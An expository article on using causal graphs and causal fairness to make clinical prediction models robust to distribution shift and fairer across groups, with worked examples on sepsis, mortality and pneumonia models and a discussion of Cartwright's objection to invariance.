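# Causal features and causal fairness as routes to robust and fair prediction

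## Prediction, distribution shift and causal graphs

A predictive model is a function fitted to past cases. In medicine, it typically takes a patient's hospital record and returns the probability of an outcome such as death, sepsis or readmission within a month. When a hospital uses a model built elsewhere, accuracy often drops because the new data differ from the training data (a difference called distribution shift), and the errors often fall more heavily on some social groups than on others. Causal features and causal fairness are proposed ways to address these problems, and both use an explicit account of which variables influence which.

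A mortality model from Toronto shows both problems. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of five academic and two community hospitals. Every 24 hours, a neural network estimated whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. When a model was moved from the community hospitals to the academic ones, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older and rose by 0.07 for younger patients. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is chance. The age contrast depends on the measure, though. AUPRC, which reflects how many of the model's alarms are correct, fell by only 0.02 for the older patients and by 0.26 for the younger ones. Models moved from academic to community hospitals maintained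 their performance.

The accuracy a model loses in a new setting varies widely. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* (Tan, Froese and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained in Amsterdam reached an AUROC of 0.60 in Boston, where the original model, trained in Boston, had reached 0.83. In *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), which tests medical models built by AI agents, sepsis models kept only 41 to 63% of their score at a new hospital, while models for two other data sets kept nearly all of theirs. In every valid run on that benchmark's four intensive-care mortality tasks, models scored lowest on the oldest third of patients.

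*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should build predictors around a map of causes, because causal knowledge helps to tell which relations will hold in other settings. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) argues that fairness depends on how a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age, influences a decision.

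### Empirical risk minimization

Standard training is indifferent to causes. Given examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, a family of candidate functions $\mathcal F$ and a loss $\ell$ that scores each error, empirical risk minimization picks the function with the smallest average loss:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

With squared error, plenty of data and a flexible enough model family, the trained model's prediction approaches the average of $Y$ among cases with features $x$, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability $P(Y=1\mid X=x)$. A feature therefore gets weight whenever it lowers the average loss, given the other features, regardless of why it correlates with the outcome.

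Epic Systems, a maker of hospital software, released a sepsis model in 2018 that had antibiotics among its predictors, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the correlation with sepsis is strong, but it depends on the doctor's judgement and can change with local prescribing habits. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list this among the possible reasons for the model's poor results in outside tests. The revised version did better at all four health systems they studied, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. That comparison cannot isolate the effect of the antibiotic predictors, because Epic also changed the type of model and each site tuned the new one on its own patients.

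A low average loss on the training data is a good guide only to performance on new cases from the same distribution. The distribution shifts over the years even within one institution. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on admissions from 2008–2010 and applied to admissions from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, of whom about 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms in the later period than in the earlier one.

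### Types of distribution shift

Call each source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital or a year, an environment. Write $P_0$ for the distribution in the training environment and $P_1$ for the one where the model is in use. The joint distribution of features and outcome splits in two ways,

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y),$$

and the usual names for shifts say which factor moves.

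Under covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, $P_0(X)\neq P_1(X)$, but patients with the same features have the same risk, $P_0(Y\mid X)=P_1(Y\mid X)$. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on younger patients and used on older ones. A model that had learned $P(Y\mid X)$ perfectly would still give every patient the right probability. Real models are least reliable for the kinds of patients that were rare in the training data, and covariate shift can make such patients common.

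Label shift means that the outcome becomes more or less common, $P_0(Y)\neq P_1(Y)$, while the distribution of features given the outcome stays the same, $P_0(X\mid Y)=P_1(X\mid Y)$. For example, a disease may be rarer in the second town but look the same in those who have it. The correct probabilities then change for everybody. Suppose a finding is nine times as frequent in the sick as in the healthy. If 10% of patients have the disease, the finding raises the probability to 50%, but if only 1% have it, the finding raises it to about 8%. A model that still returns 50% in the second case overpredicts. *Geographical validation of the Smart Triage Model by age group* reports this kind of overprediction for a children's triage model, at a Ugandan site and two Kenyan sites with lower admission rates.

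Pure label shift does not change AUROC, because AUROC compares the scores of people who have the outcome with the scores of people who do not, and neither distribution of scores has changed. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* attributes a lower AUROC and wider subgroup gaps partly to a higher rate of prolonged opioid use in the new health system. If AUROC fell, something besides the rate must also have shifted.

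In concept shift, the risk changes for patients with the same features, $P_0(Y\mid X)\neq P_1(Y\mid X)$. Strict definitions also require $P(X)$ to stay the same. When the triage researchers refitted their model on the new children under five, the association between age and the outcome changed from positive to negative. The new sample was ten times larger than the old one, so part of the reversal may be due to noise in the original estimate.

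Usage is not uniform: Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, call a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ an outcome shift. They also show how to divide up a loss of accuracy. Let $Z_0(x)$ and $Z_1(x)$ be the model's average loss for patients with features $x$ in the old and the new environment. Then

$$E_1[\ell]-E_0[\ell]=\big(E_1[Z_0]-E_0[Z_0]\big)+E_1[Z_1-Z_0].$$

The first term is the drop in accuracy caused by a change in the patients' features, and the second is the drop caused by a change in outcomes among patients with the same features. The researchers applied this division, subgroup by subgroup, to a model that predicts unplanned readmission, which they moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average but by 15.4% in one subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients. Both terms appeared to contribute, and the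 most likely source of both was the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. Once the researchers corrected the extraction, the change in features no longer produced a significant drop in any subgroup.

So choosing a remedy for a shift requires knowing how the data were generated, as well as the shift's statistical type. Butler and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical case in which two hospitals use different monitors. Reweighting the training patients to resemble the new ones does not help the sepsis model, because the measurements need to be recalibrated.

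### Structural causal models and graphs

A structural causal model writes that knowledge down as equations, one for each observed variable:

$$V_i=f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i,U_i).$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the direct causes of $V_i$, called its causal parents, and $U_i$ stands for unobserved background factors, or noise. The equation works like an assignment in a computer program, where the right side determines the left and not the other way round. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, which the standard theory assumes has no loops.

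An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the rest as they were. Take a small linear model of the kind Loftus and colleagues use, with every coefficient set to one:

$$Z=U_Z,\qquad A=Z+U_A,\qquad Y=A+Z+U_Y,$$

where the noise terms are independent with mean zero and variance one. Among cases that happen to have $A=a$, the average of $Y$ is $1.5a$. If somebody sets $A$ to $a$ from outside, written $do(A=a)$, the average is only $a$. The missing half comes from $Z$, a common cause, or confounder, of $A$ and $Y$: a high observed $A$ is a sign of a high $Z$, and a high imposed $A$ is not.

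Graphs are useful because they show which variables are independent of which, without any equations. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season $T$ affects both the running time of a lawn sprinkler $D$ and the rainfall $R$, and both of these make the pavement slippery, $S$. The arrows are $T\to D$, $T\to R$, $D\to S$ and $R\to S$. Given its parents, each variable is independent of everything that is not downstream of it (the Markov condition), so the joint distribution factorizes:

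$$P(S,R,D,T)=P(S\mid R,D)\,P(R\mid T)\,P(D\mid T)\,P(T).$$

The graph contains all three ways in which a path can pass through a variable. $T\to R\to S$ is a chain, and conditioning on rainfall blocks the information that the season carries about the pavement along that path. $D\leftarrow T\to R$ is a fork. Sprinklers run in dry seasons, so sprinkler time and rain are correlated over the year, but not within a single season. $D\to S\leftarrow R$ is a collider, which transmits information only when we condition on the middle variable. If the pavement is slippery and no rain has fallen, the sprinkler has probably been on. Colliders are common in hospital data, since two unrelated diseases that each lead to admission will be correlated among inpatients.

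The general rule is called d-separation. A set of variables $C$ blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in $C$, or a collider where neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in $C$. If $C$ blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given $C$. In the sprinkler graph, $D$ and $R$ are independent given $T$, but generally not given both $T$ and $S$. $T$ and $S$ are independent given both $D$ and $R$.

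Inferring arrows from independences often fails, so some arrows have to come from outside knowledge. For example, the chain $T\to R\to S$ and its reverse $S\to R\to T$ imply the same single independence, between $T$ and $S$ given $R$. Independence tests therefore can't distinguish the two chains, however much observational data we have on these three variables.

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) represents distribution shift by adding a node for the environment to the causal graph. An arrow from this node to a variable means that the variable's distribution given its parents may differ between environments, and a missing arrow means that it does not.

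### Causal and anti-causal prediction

Butler and colleagues use lung cancer to illustrate the environment node. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, which causes weight loss, and age, occupation and social position confound the link between smoking and cancer. Predicting cancer from smoking is causal because the feature influences the outcome, while predicting it from weight loss is anti-causal because the outcome influences the feature. Schrouff and colleagues also treat diagnosing skin disease from photographs as anti-causal, since the disease produces the appearance in the image, while age and sex affect both.

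If a health service widens its screening programme, doctors find cancers earlier, when patients have lost less weight. The graph therefore gains an arrow from screening policy to weight loss, which makes weight loss a collider between policy and cancer. A model that conditions on weight loss opens the path between policy and cancer, so a loss of five kilograms can indicate a different probability of cancer under the new policy than under the old one.

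Anti-causal features are nevertheless very informative, which is why empirical risk minimization keeps them. Suppose a risk factor $X_1$ has variance one, the outcome is $Y=X_1+U_Y$ and a symptom is $X_2=Y+U_2$, with independent noise of variance one in each equation. The best predictor from both features is $(X_1+X_2)/2$, and its mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for the risk factor alone. At a hospital that measures the symptom less precisely, with noise variance 9, the same predictor has an error of 2.5, while the error from the risk factor alone is still 1.

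Symptoms and measurements differ in how well they keep their predictive value from one hospital to another. In Tan and colleagues' comparison of Boston and Amsterdam, laboratory tests lost their predictive value or even reversed it, while heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and a coma score partly made up for the loss. All of these largely reflect the effects of illness on the body. One of the laboratory tests, blood urea nitrogen, was missing for 86.5% of the Amsterdam data and 0.5% of the Boston data, so which measurements a hospital usually takes matters as well as the direction of the causal arrow.

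### Group fairness metrics

The most common definitions of fairness in prediction compare groups using only observed data, without a causal graph. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, $Y$ the true outcome and $\hat Y$ the prediction, with 1 meaning "high risk".

| Metric | Equal rates across groups $a$ and $a'$ | As independence |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a')$ | $\hat Y\perp A$ |
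| Equalized odds | $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=a')$ for $y=0,1$ | $\hat Y\perp A\mid Y$ |
| Calibration by group | $P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=\hat y,A=a)=P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=\hat y,A=a')$ for every $\hat y$ | $Y\perp A\mid\hat Y$ |

For a mortality model, demographic parity would mean flagging the same share of old and young patients, which makes little sense when the old die more often. Equalized odds requires that the model flag the same share of the patients who go on to die in each age group, and likewise the same share of the survivors. Calibration by group requires that a given prediction mean the same risk for an old patient as for a young one. (Stricter versions add that a score of 30% must correspond to a real risk of 30%.)

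When the outcome is more common in one group than in another, these requirements conflict. Let $p$ be the outcome's base rate in a group, and let TPR and FPR be the shares of true cases and of non-cases that the model flags. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged person is a true case are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Equalized odds makes the second factor the same in both groups, so if their base rates differ, the products differ and calibration fails. The arithmetic is the same as for label shift, with groups in place of hospitals. If TPR is 80% and FPR is 20%, a flag is right 80% of the time in a group with a base rate of 50%, but only 50% of the time in a group with a base rate of 20%. Demographic parity conflicts with both equalized odds and calibration when base rates differ. In a group with base rate $p$, the model flags a share $p\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}$,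 which under equalized odds varies with $p$ unless TPR equals FPR, and then the prediction is useless. Parity and calibration together would imply $Y\perp A$, which means equal base rates. Loftus and colleagues credit Kleinberg and co-workers and Chouldechova with proving that equalized odds and calibration are compatible only in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal base rates. The conflict became public over COMPAS, a score for the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica showed that COMPAS violated equalized odds and accused it of racial bias, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was calibrated.

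Neither side could tell from its figures where the difference between the groups came from. If the police are readier to record a parole violation against members of a minority, the bias is already in $Y$, and a model can satisfy equalized odds or calibration while reproducing it. Loftus and colleagues' other example is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973, where about 44.3% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants got in. Departments admitted men and women at about the same rates, but a larger share of the women had applied to the most selective ones. In a causal graph, sex influences admission through the choice of department, a variable that appears in none of the three metrics. Whether that path is acceptable depends on what shaped the choice. The researchers who first analyzed the Berkeley figures thought that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded and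 poorly funded fields.

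## Why causal relations should stay stable when the data change

The case for predicting from causes rests on the expectation that the relation between an outcome and its direct causes will stay the same when other parts of the system change, while most other correlations will be less stable. Part of this expectation is a theorem with a very short proof. The rest is a judgement about which processes tend to change, and most of the disagreement is about this judgement.

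### From separate mechanisms to a stable prediction

Take again the small model with a risk factor $X_1$, an outcome $Y$ and a symptom $X_2$, but let the strength of the symptom be a number $g$ that can differ between hospitals:

$$X_1=U_1,\qquad Y=X_1+U_Y,\qquad X_2=gY+U_2.$$

The noise terms are independent and normal, with mean zero and variance one. The graph is $X_1\to Y\to X_2$, so the joint distribution has one factor per variable:

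$$P(x_1,y,x_2)=P(x_1)\,P(y\mid x_1)\,P(x_2\mid y).$$

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, call these factors causal mechanisms. Other factorizations, such as $P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)\,P(y\mid x_1,x_2)$, are just as correct mathematically, but their factors need not correspond to any process in the world.

An intervention can change more terms in one factorization than in the other. Suppose a hospital starts to give a drug that suppresses the symptom, so that $g$ drops from 1 to 0. This replaces the equation for $X_2$ and leaves the other two unchanged, so only $P(x_2\mid y)$ changes in the causal factorization. In the alternative one, both $P(x_2\mid x_1)$ and $P(y\mid x_1,x_2)$ change, and the latter is what empirical risk minimization estimates when it has both features. The best prediction from both features is $(X_1+gX_2)/(1+g^2)$, whose weights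 depend on $g$ even though the equation for $Y$ does not. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$, whatever $g$ is.

In general, let $Y=f_Y(\mathrm{pa}(Y),U_Y)$, where $\mathrm{pa}(Y)$ are the direct causes of $Y$ and the noise $U_Y$ is independent of them. Suppose environments can change the features in any way that leaves $f_Y$ and the distribution of $U_Y$ unchanged. Once we fix the direct causes, the only randomness left in $Y$ comes from $U_Y$. The distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes therefore depends only on $f_Y$ and the distribution of $U_Y$, so it is the same in every environment. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial and traces the result to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

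A conditional distribution is invariant if it stays the same in every environment. Invariance is not enough to make a predictor useful. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) points out, for nearly the same three-variable model, that a regression that uses no features is also invariant but predicts very little.

### Why mechanisms might change separately

The proof assumes that a change in the features leaves the outcome's equation unchanged. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give the usual reason to expect this. They assume that the mechanism $P(\text{effect}\mid\text{cause})$ contains no information about the distribution $P(\text{cause})$, and vice versa, so if one changes, there is no reason to believe that the other changes at the same time. This assumption is a hypothesis about nature that doesn't follow from the definition of a structural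 causal model.

Altitude and temperature are the standard illustration. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) describes weather stations between sea level and 2,960 metres, where the temperature drops by roughly one degree for every hundred metres of height. If we lift a thermometer with a balloon, it shows a lower temperature, but heating a town does not lower its altitude. A mountainous country and a flat one have very different distributions of altitude, but air cools with height in both, so $P(\text{temperature}\mid\text{altitude})$ can carry over from one to the other. $P(\text{altitude}\mid\text{temperature})$ can't, because a cold station is probably high up in the mountainous country but not in the flat one.

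That asymmetry is general because, by Bayes' rule, $P(\text{cause}\mid\text{effect})$ combines the mechanism with the distribution of the cause, so it usually changes when either does. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) applies the same reasoning to lung cancer, which develops in the same way across cities even though lifestyle, income and surroundings differ. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of splicing, the process by which cells cut and rejoin copies of their genes. The basic machinery is plausibly stable across species whose genomes differ a good deal, so a causal model of splicing might carry over between them.

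Researchers can test a consequence of the independence assumption. Suppose we have some patients with known outcomes and many more for whom we know only the features. The extra patients improve our estimate of $P(X)$. If the features cause the outcome, $P(X)$ carries no information about $P(Y\mid X)$, so the extra patients should not help us predict the outcome. If the outcome causes the features, they may help, since two clusters of symptoms, for example, suggest two diseases. Schölkopf and colleagues compared this prediction with the results of three earlier studies and found support for it. However, the comparison tests independence only within a data set, which is weaker than showing that mechanisms stay the same from one place to the next.

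### Biological processes and hospital habits

Many correlations in hospital data arise from decisions, equipment and paperwork. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2022) describes a study of three-year mortality at one hospital. For 68% of the laboratory tests, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result. The timing depends on hospital rules and doctors' preferences, so its relation to mortality varies a great deal between hospitals. The paper also describes a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays and had learned to use text, orientation and colouring in the images, which depend on the machine and the technician. The model's accuracy fell at similar medical centres elsewhere.

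The relation between illness and test orders is causal, since a patient's condition and the hospital's rules together cause the order, and the graph has arrows for both. But this mechanism changes more easily than the one by which a tumour grows. A committee can rewrite an ordering rule in an afternoon, an insurer can change what it pays for, and a department can buy a new scanner. No such decision can stop tobacco smoke from damaging lung cells, and lungs work in much the same way in Boston and Amsterdam.

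Schölkopf and von Kügelgen turn this into a working principle, the sparse mechanism shift, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few mechanisms rather than all of them. The principle doesn't specify which few. We believe biology is more stable than billing because of what we know about both, and that kind of knowledge is much less reassuring when the outcome is income or a vote, where the mechanism itself consists of people's decisions and institutions' rules.

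### The smallest worst-case error

Suppose we don't know which environment comes next and want to limit the damage. For a set $\mathcal Q$ of possible distributions, the minimax predictor is the function with the smallest worst-case error,

$$\min_f\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ E_Q\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big].$$

In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) proved that if the distribution of $Y$ given some subset of features is the same in every environment, then the average of $Y$ given that subset is a minimax predictor over $\mathcal Q$, the set of all distributions that share this conditional distribution, however much they differ otherwise. The direct causes of $Y$ are such a subset as long as nobody intervenes on $Y$.

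Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, give a short proof for interventions that set every feature to a chosen value. Write $Y=f^*(X)+U_Y$, where $f^*$ uses only the direct causes and the noise has mean zero. If an environment sets the features to $a$, the error of a predictor $f$ is

$$\big(f^*(a)-f(a)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(U_Y).$$

The error of $f^*$ is $\mathrm{Var}(U_Y)$ in every such environment. Any other function differs from $f^*$ at some point $a$, and its error is larger in the environment that sets the features to $a$. So $f^*$ is the only minimax predictor. Bing and colleagues assume that the outcome affects none of the features, but the same argument works when some features are symptoms, because setting a symptom from outside cuts its link to the disease.

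The proof also shows that the comparison depends on extreme environments, in which somebody has set every symptom by hand, so symptoms carry no information about the disease. In real hospitals symptoms do carry information about the disease, and the three-variable model shows how much this difference matters.

### A worked example

Train on data with $g=1$, so that the best predictor from both features is again $(X_1+X_2)/2$. When $g$ changes, the prediction error is

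$$Y-\tfrac12(X_1+X_2)=\tfrac{1-g}{2}X_1+\big(1-\tfrac g2\big)U_Y-\tfrac12U_2,$$

and since the three terms are independent, the mean squared error is

$$\tfrac{(1-g)^2}{4}+\big(1-\tfrac g2\big)^2+\tfrac14=1.5-1.5g+0.5g^2.$$

The causal predictor $X_1$ misses by $U_Y$, so its error is 1 whatever $g$ is.

| $g$ in the new environment | Error of $(X_1+X_2)/2$ | Error of $X_1$ | Error after refitting on the new environment |
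|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two errors are equal when $g^2-3g+1=0$, so the causal predictor has the lower error only if $g$ is below about 0.38 or above about 2.62. Even if the symptom loses half its strength, using it still gives a lower error than leaving it out. If the symptom becomes somewhat stronger, the ordinary predictor does better than it did in training.

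The minimax result holds when $g$ is unbounded. A predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ has error $(1-a-bg)^2+(1-bg)^2+b^2$, which grows without bound as $g$ does, unless $b=0$. Minimizing the worst-case error therefore means dropping the symptom and setting $a=1$. *Invariant Risk Minimization* allows an environment that sets $X_2$ to one million, where the ordinary predictor would be off by about half a million. But if we know that $g$ will stay between 0.5 and 1.5, the ordinary predictor has a worst-case error of 0.875 and beats the causal one on the minimax criterion too.

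Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, use simulated data to reach the same conclusion, that causal features give the best accuracy only when the shift is strong. Their tests on real data sets address whether real shifts are that strong.

Many users care more about average error across future environments than about error in the worst one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyzed a model with the same structure, in which the coefficient $g$ varies at random between environments. If $g$ varies around zero, a regression on the pooled data does no better on average than the invariant predictor, and usually does worse. If it varies around some other value, the invariant predictor is guaranteed to do better on average only when the variation is large enough. In the example above, let $g$ vary around 1 with variance $v$. The ordinary predictor's average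 error is then $0.5+0.5v$, so the causal predictor has a lower average error only if $v$ exceeds 1. If $g$ is roughly normally distributed, a variance of 1 would mean that the symptom's coefficient changes sign in about one hospital in six.

Features that are not causes can also be stable when only some mechanisms can shift. If hospitals differ only in when they order tests, a symptom unrelated to test orders is safe to use, although it is not a cause. According to a graphical condition from Subbaswamy and colleagues, the distribution of $Y$ given a set of features is stable if the outcome's own mechanism is stable and no unblocked path between those features and $Y$ passes through an arrow that can change. Using only direct causes would discard stable information in such cases, and procedures for choosing features try to avoid that.

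Using all the stable information also doesn't guarantee the smallest worst-case error. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives a counterexample in which dropping a feature with a stable relation to the outcome lowers that error. Subbaswamy and colleagues found a related complication when they reweighted records of 278,947 emergency visits to imitate a hundred hospitals with different policies for ordering a lactate test. A sepsis model trained for the worst case had the best worst-case performance, but only by a small margin over another stable model, which looked better on average. When they scored the same models with a different loss function, the worst-case model lost its lead.

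### When a cause is missing: asthma and pneumonia

The guarantee for direct causes requires data on all of them. A missing cause is harmless if it is independent of the others and has the same distribution everywhere, because then it only adds noise. But if the air is dirtier in the new city and the model has no measure of pollution, its predictions will be too low for everybody. The most troublesome omission is a mediator, a variable that carries part of a feature's effect to the outcome.

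Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a model to predict death from pneumonia, using a method that lets doctors inspect what each feature contributes. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with a history of asthma than for other patients. Because doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment brought their death rate below the average. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home could have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

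A hypothetical example shows what stays stable and what changes. Suppose that without intensive care, 15% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia die, compared with 10% of other pneumonia patients, and that intensive care halves both risks. Hospital A gives intensive care to 90% of the asthmatic patients and 10% of the others. Hospital B gives it to 10% of each group.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
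| Deaths at hospital A | 8.25% | 9.5% |
| Deaths at hospital B | 14.25% | 9.5% |
| Deaths without intensive care, at either hospital | 15% | 10% |
| Deaths with intensive care, at either hospital | 7.5% | 5% |

Asthma influences death at both hospitals, so it is a causal feature by any definition. Its total effect at hospital A is protective. An estimate of that effect from hospital A is correct there but badly wrong at hospital B, because part of the effect goes through a treatment policy that the two hospitals do not share. Using a causal feature is therefore not enough for stable predictions when the model leaves out the mediator, which here is intensive care. The risk given both asthma and intensive care is the same at both hospitals, as the theory requires.

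Adding intensive care as a feature would restore invariance but would not solve the doctor's problem, because at the time of the decision nobody knows who will get it. The doctor needs to know the risk if the patient does not get intensive care, which is 15% against 10%. This risk is harder to estimate from real data than from this table, because sicker patients are more likely both to enter intensive care and to die.

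### Hidden confounders and changes in the outcome itself

That last difficulty is an instance of hidden confounding, which breaks another step of the argument. If an unobserved variable affects both a feature and the outcome, the noise in the outcome's equation is no longer independent of the feature. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) notes that regression on the causes may then give different answers in different environments.

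In the confounded model from the introduction to causal graphs, $A=Z+U_A$ and $Y=A+Z+U_Y$. A regression of $Y$ on $A$ gave a slope of 1.5, although the causal effect is 1. Suppose $Z$ is hidden, and in a new environment the variance of $U_A$ is 9 instead of 1. A high value of $A$ is now a weaker sign of a high $Z$, and the slope falls to 1.1. The relation that a model learns from the data has changed, even though $A$ is a direct cause of $Y$ and the equation for $Y$ is the same.

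The true coefficient would still be a safe choice. Predicting $Y$ by $A$ has an error of 2 in both environments, while predicting it by $1.5A$ has an error of 1.5 in the old environment and 3.5 in the new one. But ordinary regression on the training data gives 1.5, so we would need an experiment or some other source of causal knowledge to find the true coefficient, 1. If the distribution of $Z$ also changes, even the true coefficient no longer has the same error in both environments.

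Butler and colleagues describe a case in which a model uses prescriptions of donepezil, a dementia drug, to predict severe dementia two years later. In a clinic where doctors prescribe the drug only when symptoms are advanced, a prescription is a sign that severe dementia is near. It is a much weaker sign in a clinic that prescribes the drug at the earliest symptoms. The patient's current condition influences both the prescription and the later outcome, so a model with a good measure of that condition would rely less on the prescription.

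The outcome's mechanism can change even when every cause has been measured. A better treatment may lower the risk for patients with the same features, or the definition of the recorded outcome may change. Butler and colleagues mention that the official definition of sepsis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure. Two patients with identical bodies and records can therefore have different labels if one was labeled under the old definition and the other under the new one. Bühlmann notes that when environments act directly on the outcome, typically no subset of the features, including the causal ones, gives an invariant prediction.

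Researchers can check for such changes among the environments they have, but not in one they haven't seen. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assume that the invariance extends to the new environment. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong and that the training data cannot test it, but they doubt that anyone can prove much about unseen environments without something like it.

Even when a causal relation is stable, a model can get it wrong for patients who were rare in the training data. If a risk rises gradually until age 60 and steeply afterwards, a model trained mostly on people under 60 may predict the same gradual rise for everyone.

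### What is stable when the outcome causes the features

According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), researchers began with the intuition that classifiers should be robust because they learn causal mechanisms, but then noticed that many classifiers predict a cause from its effects. In handwriting recognition, for example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, and the classifier infers the intended digit from that image.

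In such problems, the independence assumption applies to $P(X\mid Y)$, the way the outcome produces the features. If only the base rate changes, the result is label shift, and Schölkopf and colleagues recommend modelling $P(X\mid Y)$ and computing the prediction for the new environment with Bayes' rule:

$$P_1(Y\mid X)=\frac{P(X\mid Y)\,P_1(Y)}{\sum_y P(X\mid y)\,P_1(y)}.$$

The new base rate $P_1(Y)$ is often unknown, but sometimes we can work it out from the features alone. Suppose a finding occurs in 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and 30% of the training patients were sick. A training patient with the finding had a 77% chance of being sick. At a new hospital, where we have no diagnoses yet, 17% of patients have the finding. If $p$ is the share of sick patients, then $0.8p+0.1(1-p)=0.17$, which gives $p=10\%$. A patient there with the finding has a 47% chance of being sick. This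 works only if different base rates produce different distributions of features and the disease still produces the finding in the same way.

The second requirement fails when $g$ changes in the linear example, and correcting the base rate cannot repair that. Only some of the features may remain stable. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) discusses a system that screened for diabetic eye disease at eleven clinics in Thailand and performed very differently from one clinic to another. The disease damages blood vessels in the retina in the same way everywhere, so the damaged vessels keep their relation to the disease. But the photograph also depends on the lighting, the camera and the use of eye drops. If staff at one clinic leave the light on for patients who see badly, brightness becomes a sign of the disease at that clinic only.

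Many medical features are neither causes nor effects of the outcome. A death next week cannot affect a blood test today, and the test result usually does not cause the death. The result and the death both reflect an illness that the record only partly describes. Butler and colleagues therefore restrict anti-causal prediction to diagnosis, where the disease is already present, and exclude prognosis. For prognosis, the practical question is often whether a measurement tracks the illness in the same way at every hospital.

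### Cartwright's objection

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, has long argued that causal regularities are mostly local. In her view, a cause produces its usual effect only while a particular arrangement of other things is in place. In *Hunting Causes and Using Them* (2007), she also disputes that we can generally change one causal relation without changing others. If she is right, a relation that is causal in one setting may not hold in another.

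Cartwright's best-known illustration, developed with Jeremy Hardie in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), is about class size. In the 1980s, a large randomized experiment in Tennessee found that pupils learned more in smaller classes. Random assignment rules out confounding, so this was about as good as causal evidence in education gets. In 1996, California began reducing class sizes across the state, and the results were disappointing. The state suddenly needed many more teachers and classrooms, so schools hired teachers without full qualifications and took over rooms used for other purposes. In Tennessee, small classes had helped in combination with enough good teachers and space, which Cartwright and Hardie call support factors.

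Defenders of invariance can reply that the relation found in Tennessee was incomplete. Learning depends on class size, teaching and space together, and that fuller relation may well be the same in both states. On this account, California changed the other causes but not the mechanism. The case then resembles the pneumonia and asthma example, because reducing class sizes across a whole state affects the supply of good teachers, and a model that omits this mediator gives the wrong answer.

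The reply is sound in principle but limited in practice. The relation is stable only when it includes all the support factors, and someone has to know what they are before using the model in a new setting. If nearly every teacher in the Tennessee experiment was qualified, the Tennessee data cannot show what happens when many are not. A defender who adds a missing factor after each failure can always save the claim of invariance, but the claim then predicts nothing. It has content only if modellers commit in advance to a list of causes and to the changes they expect. For the physiology of the lung, they can base the list on a long record of experiments in many places. The record is much shorter for schools and somewhere in between for a hospital's death rate, which depends on both physiology and the hospital. Data from several unlike environments help, because a model can learn the effect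 of a support factor only if the factor varies in the training data.

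## Choosing stable features in tabular data

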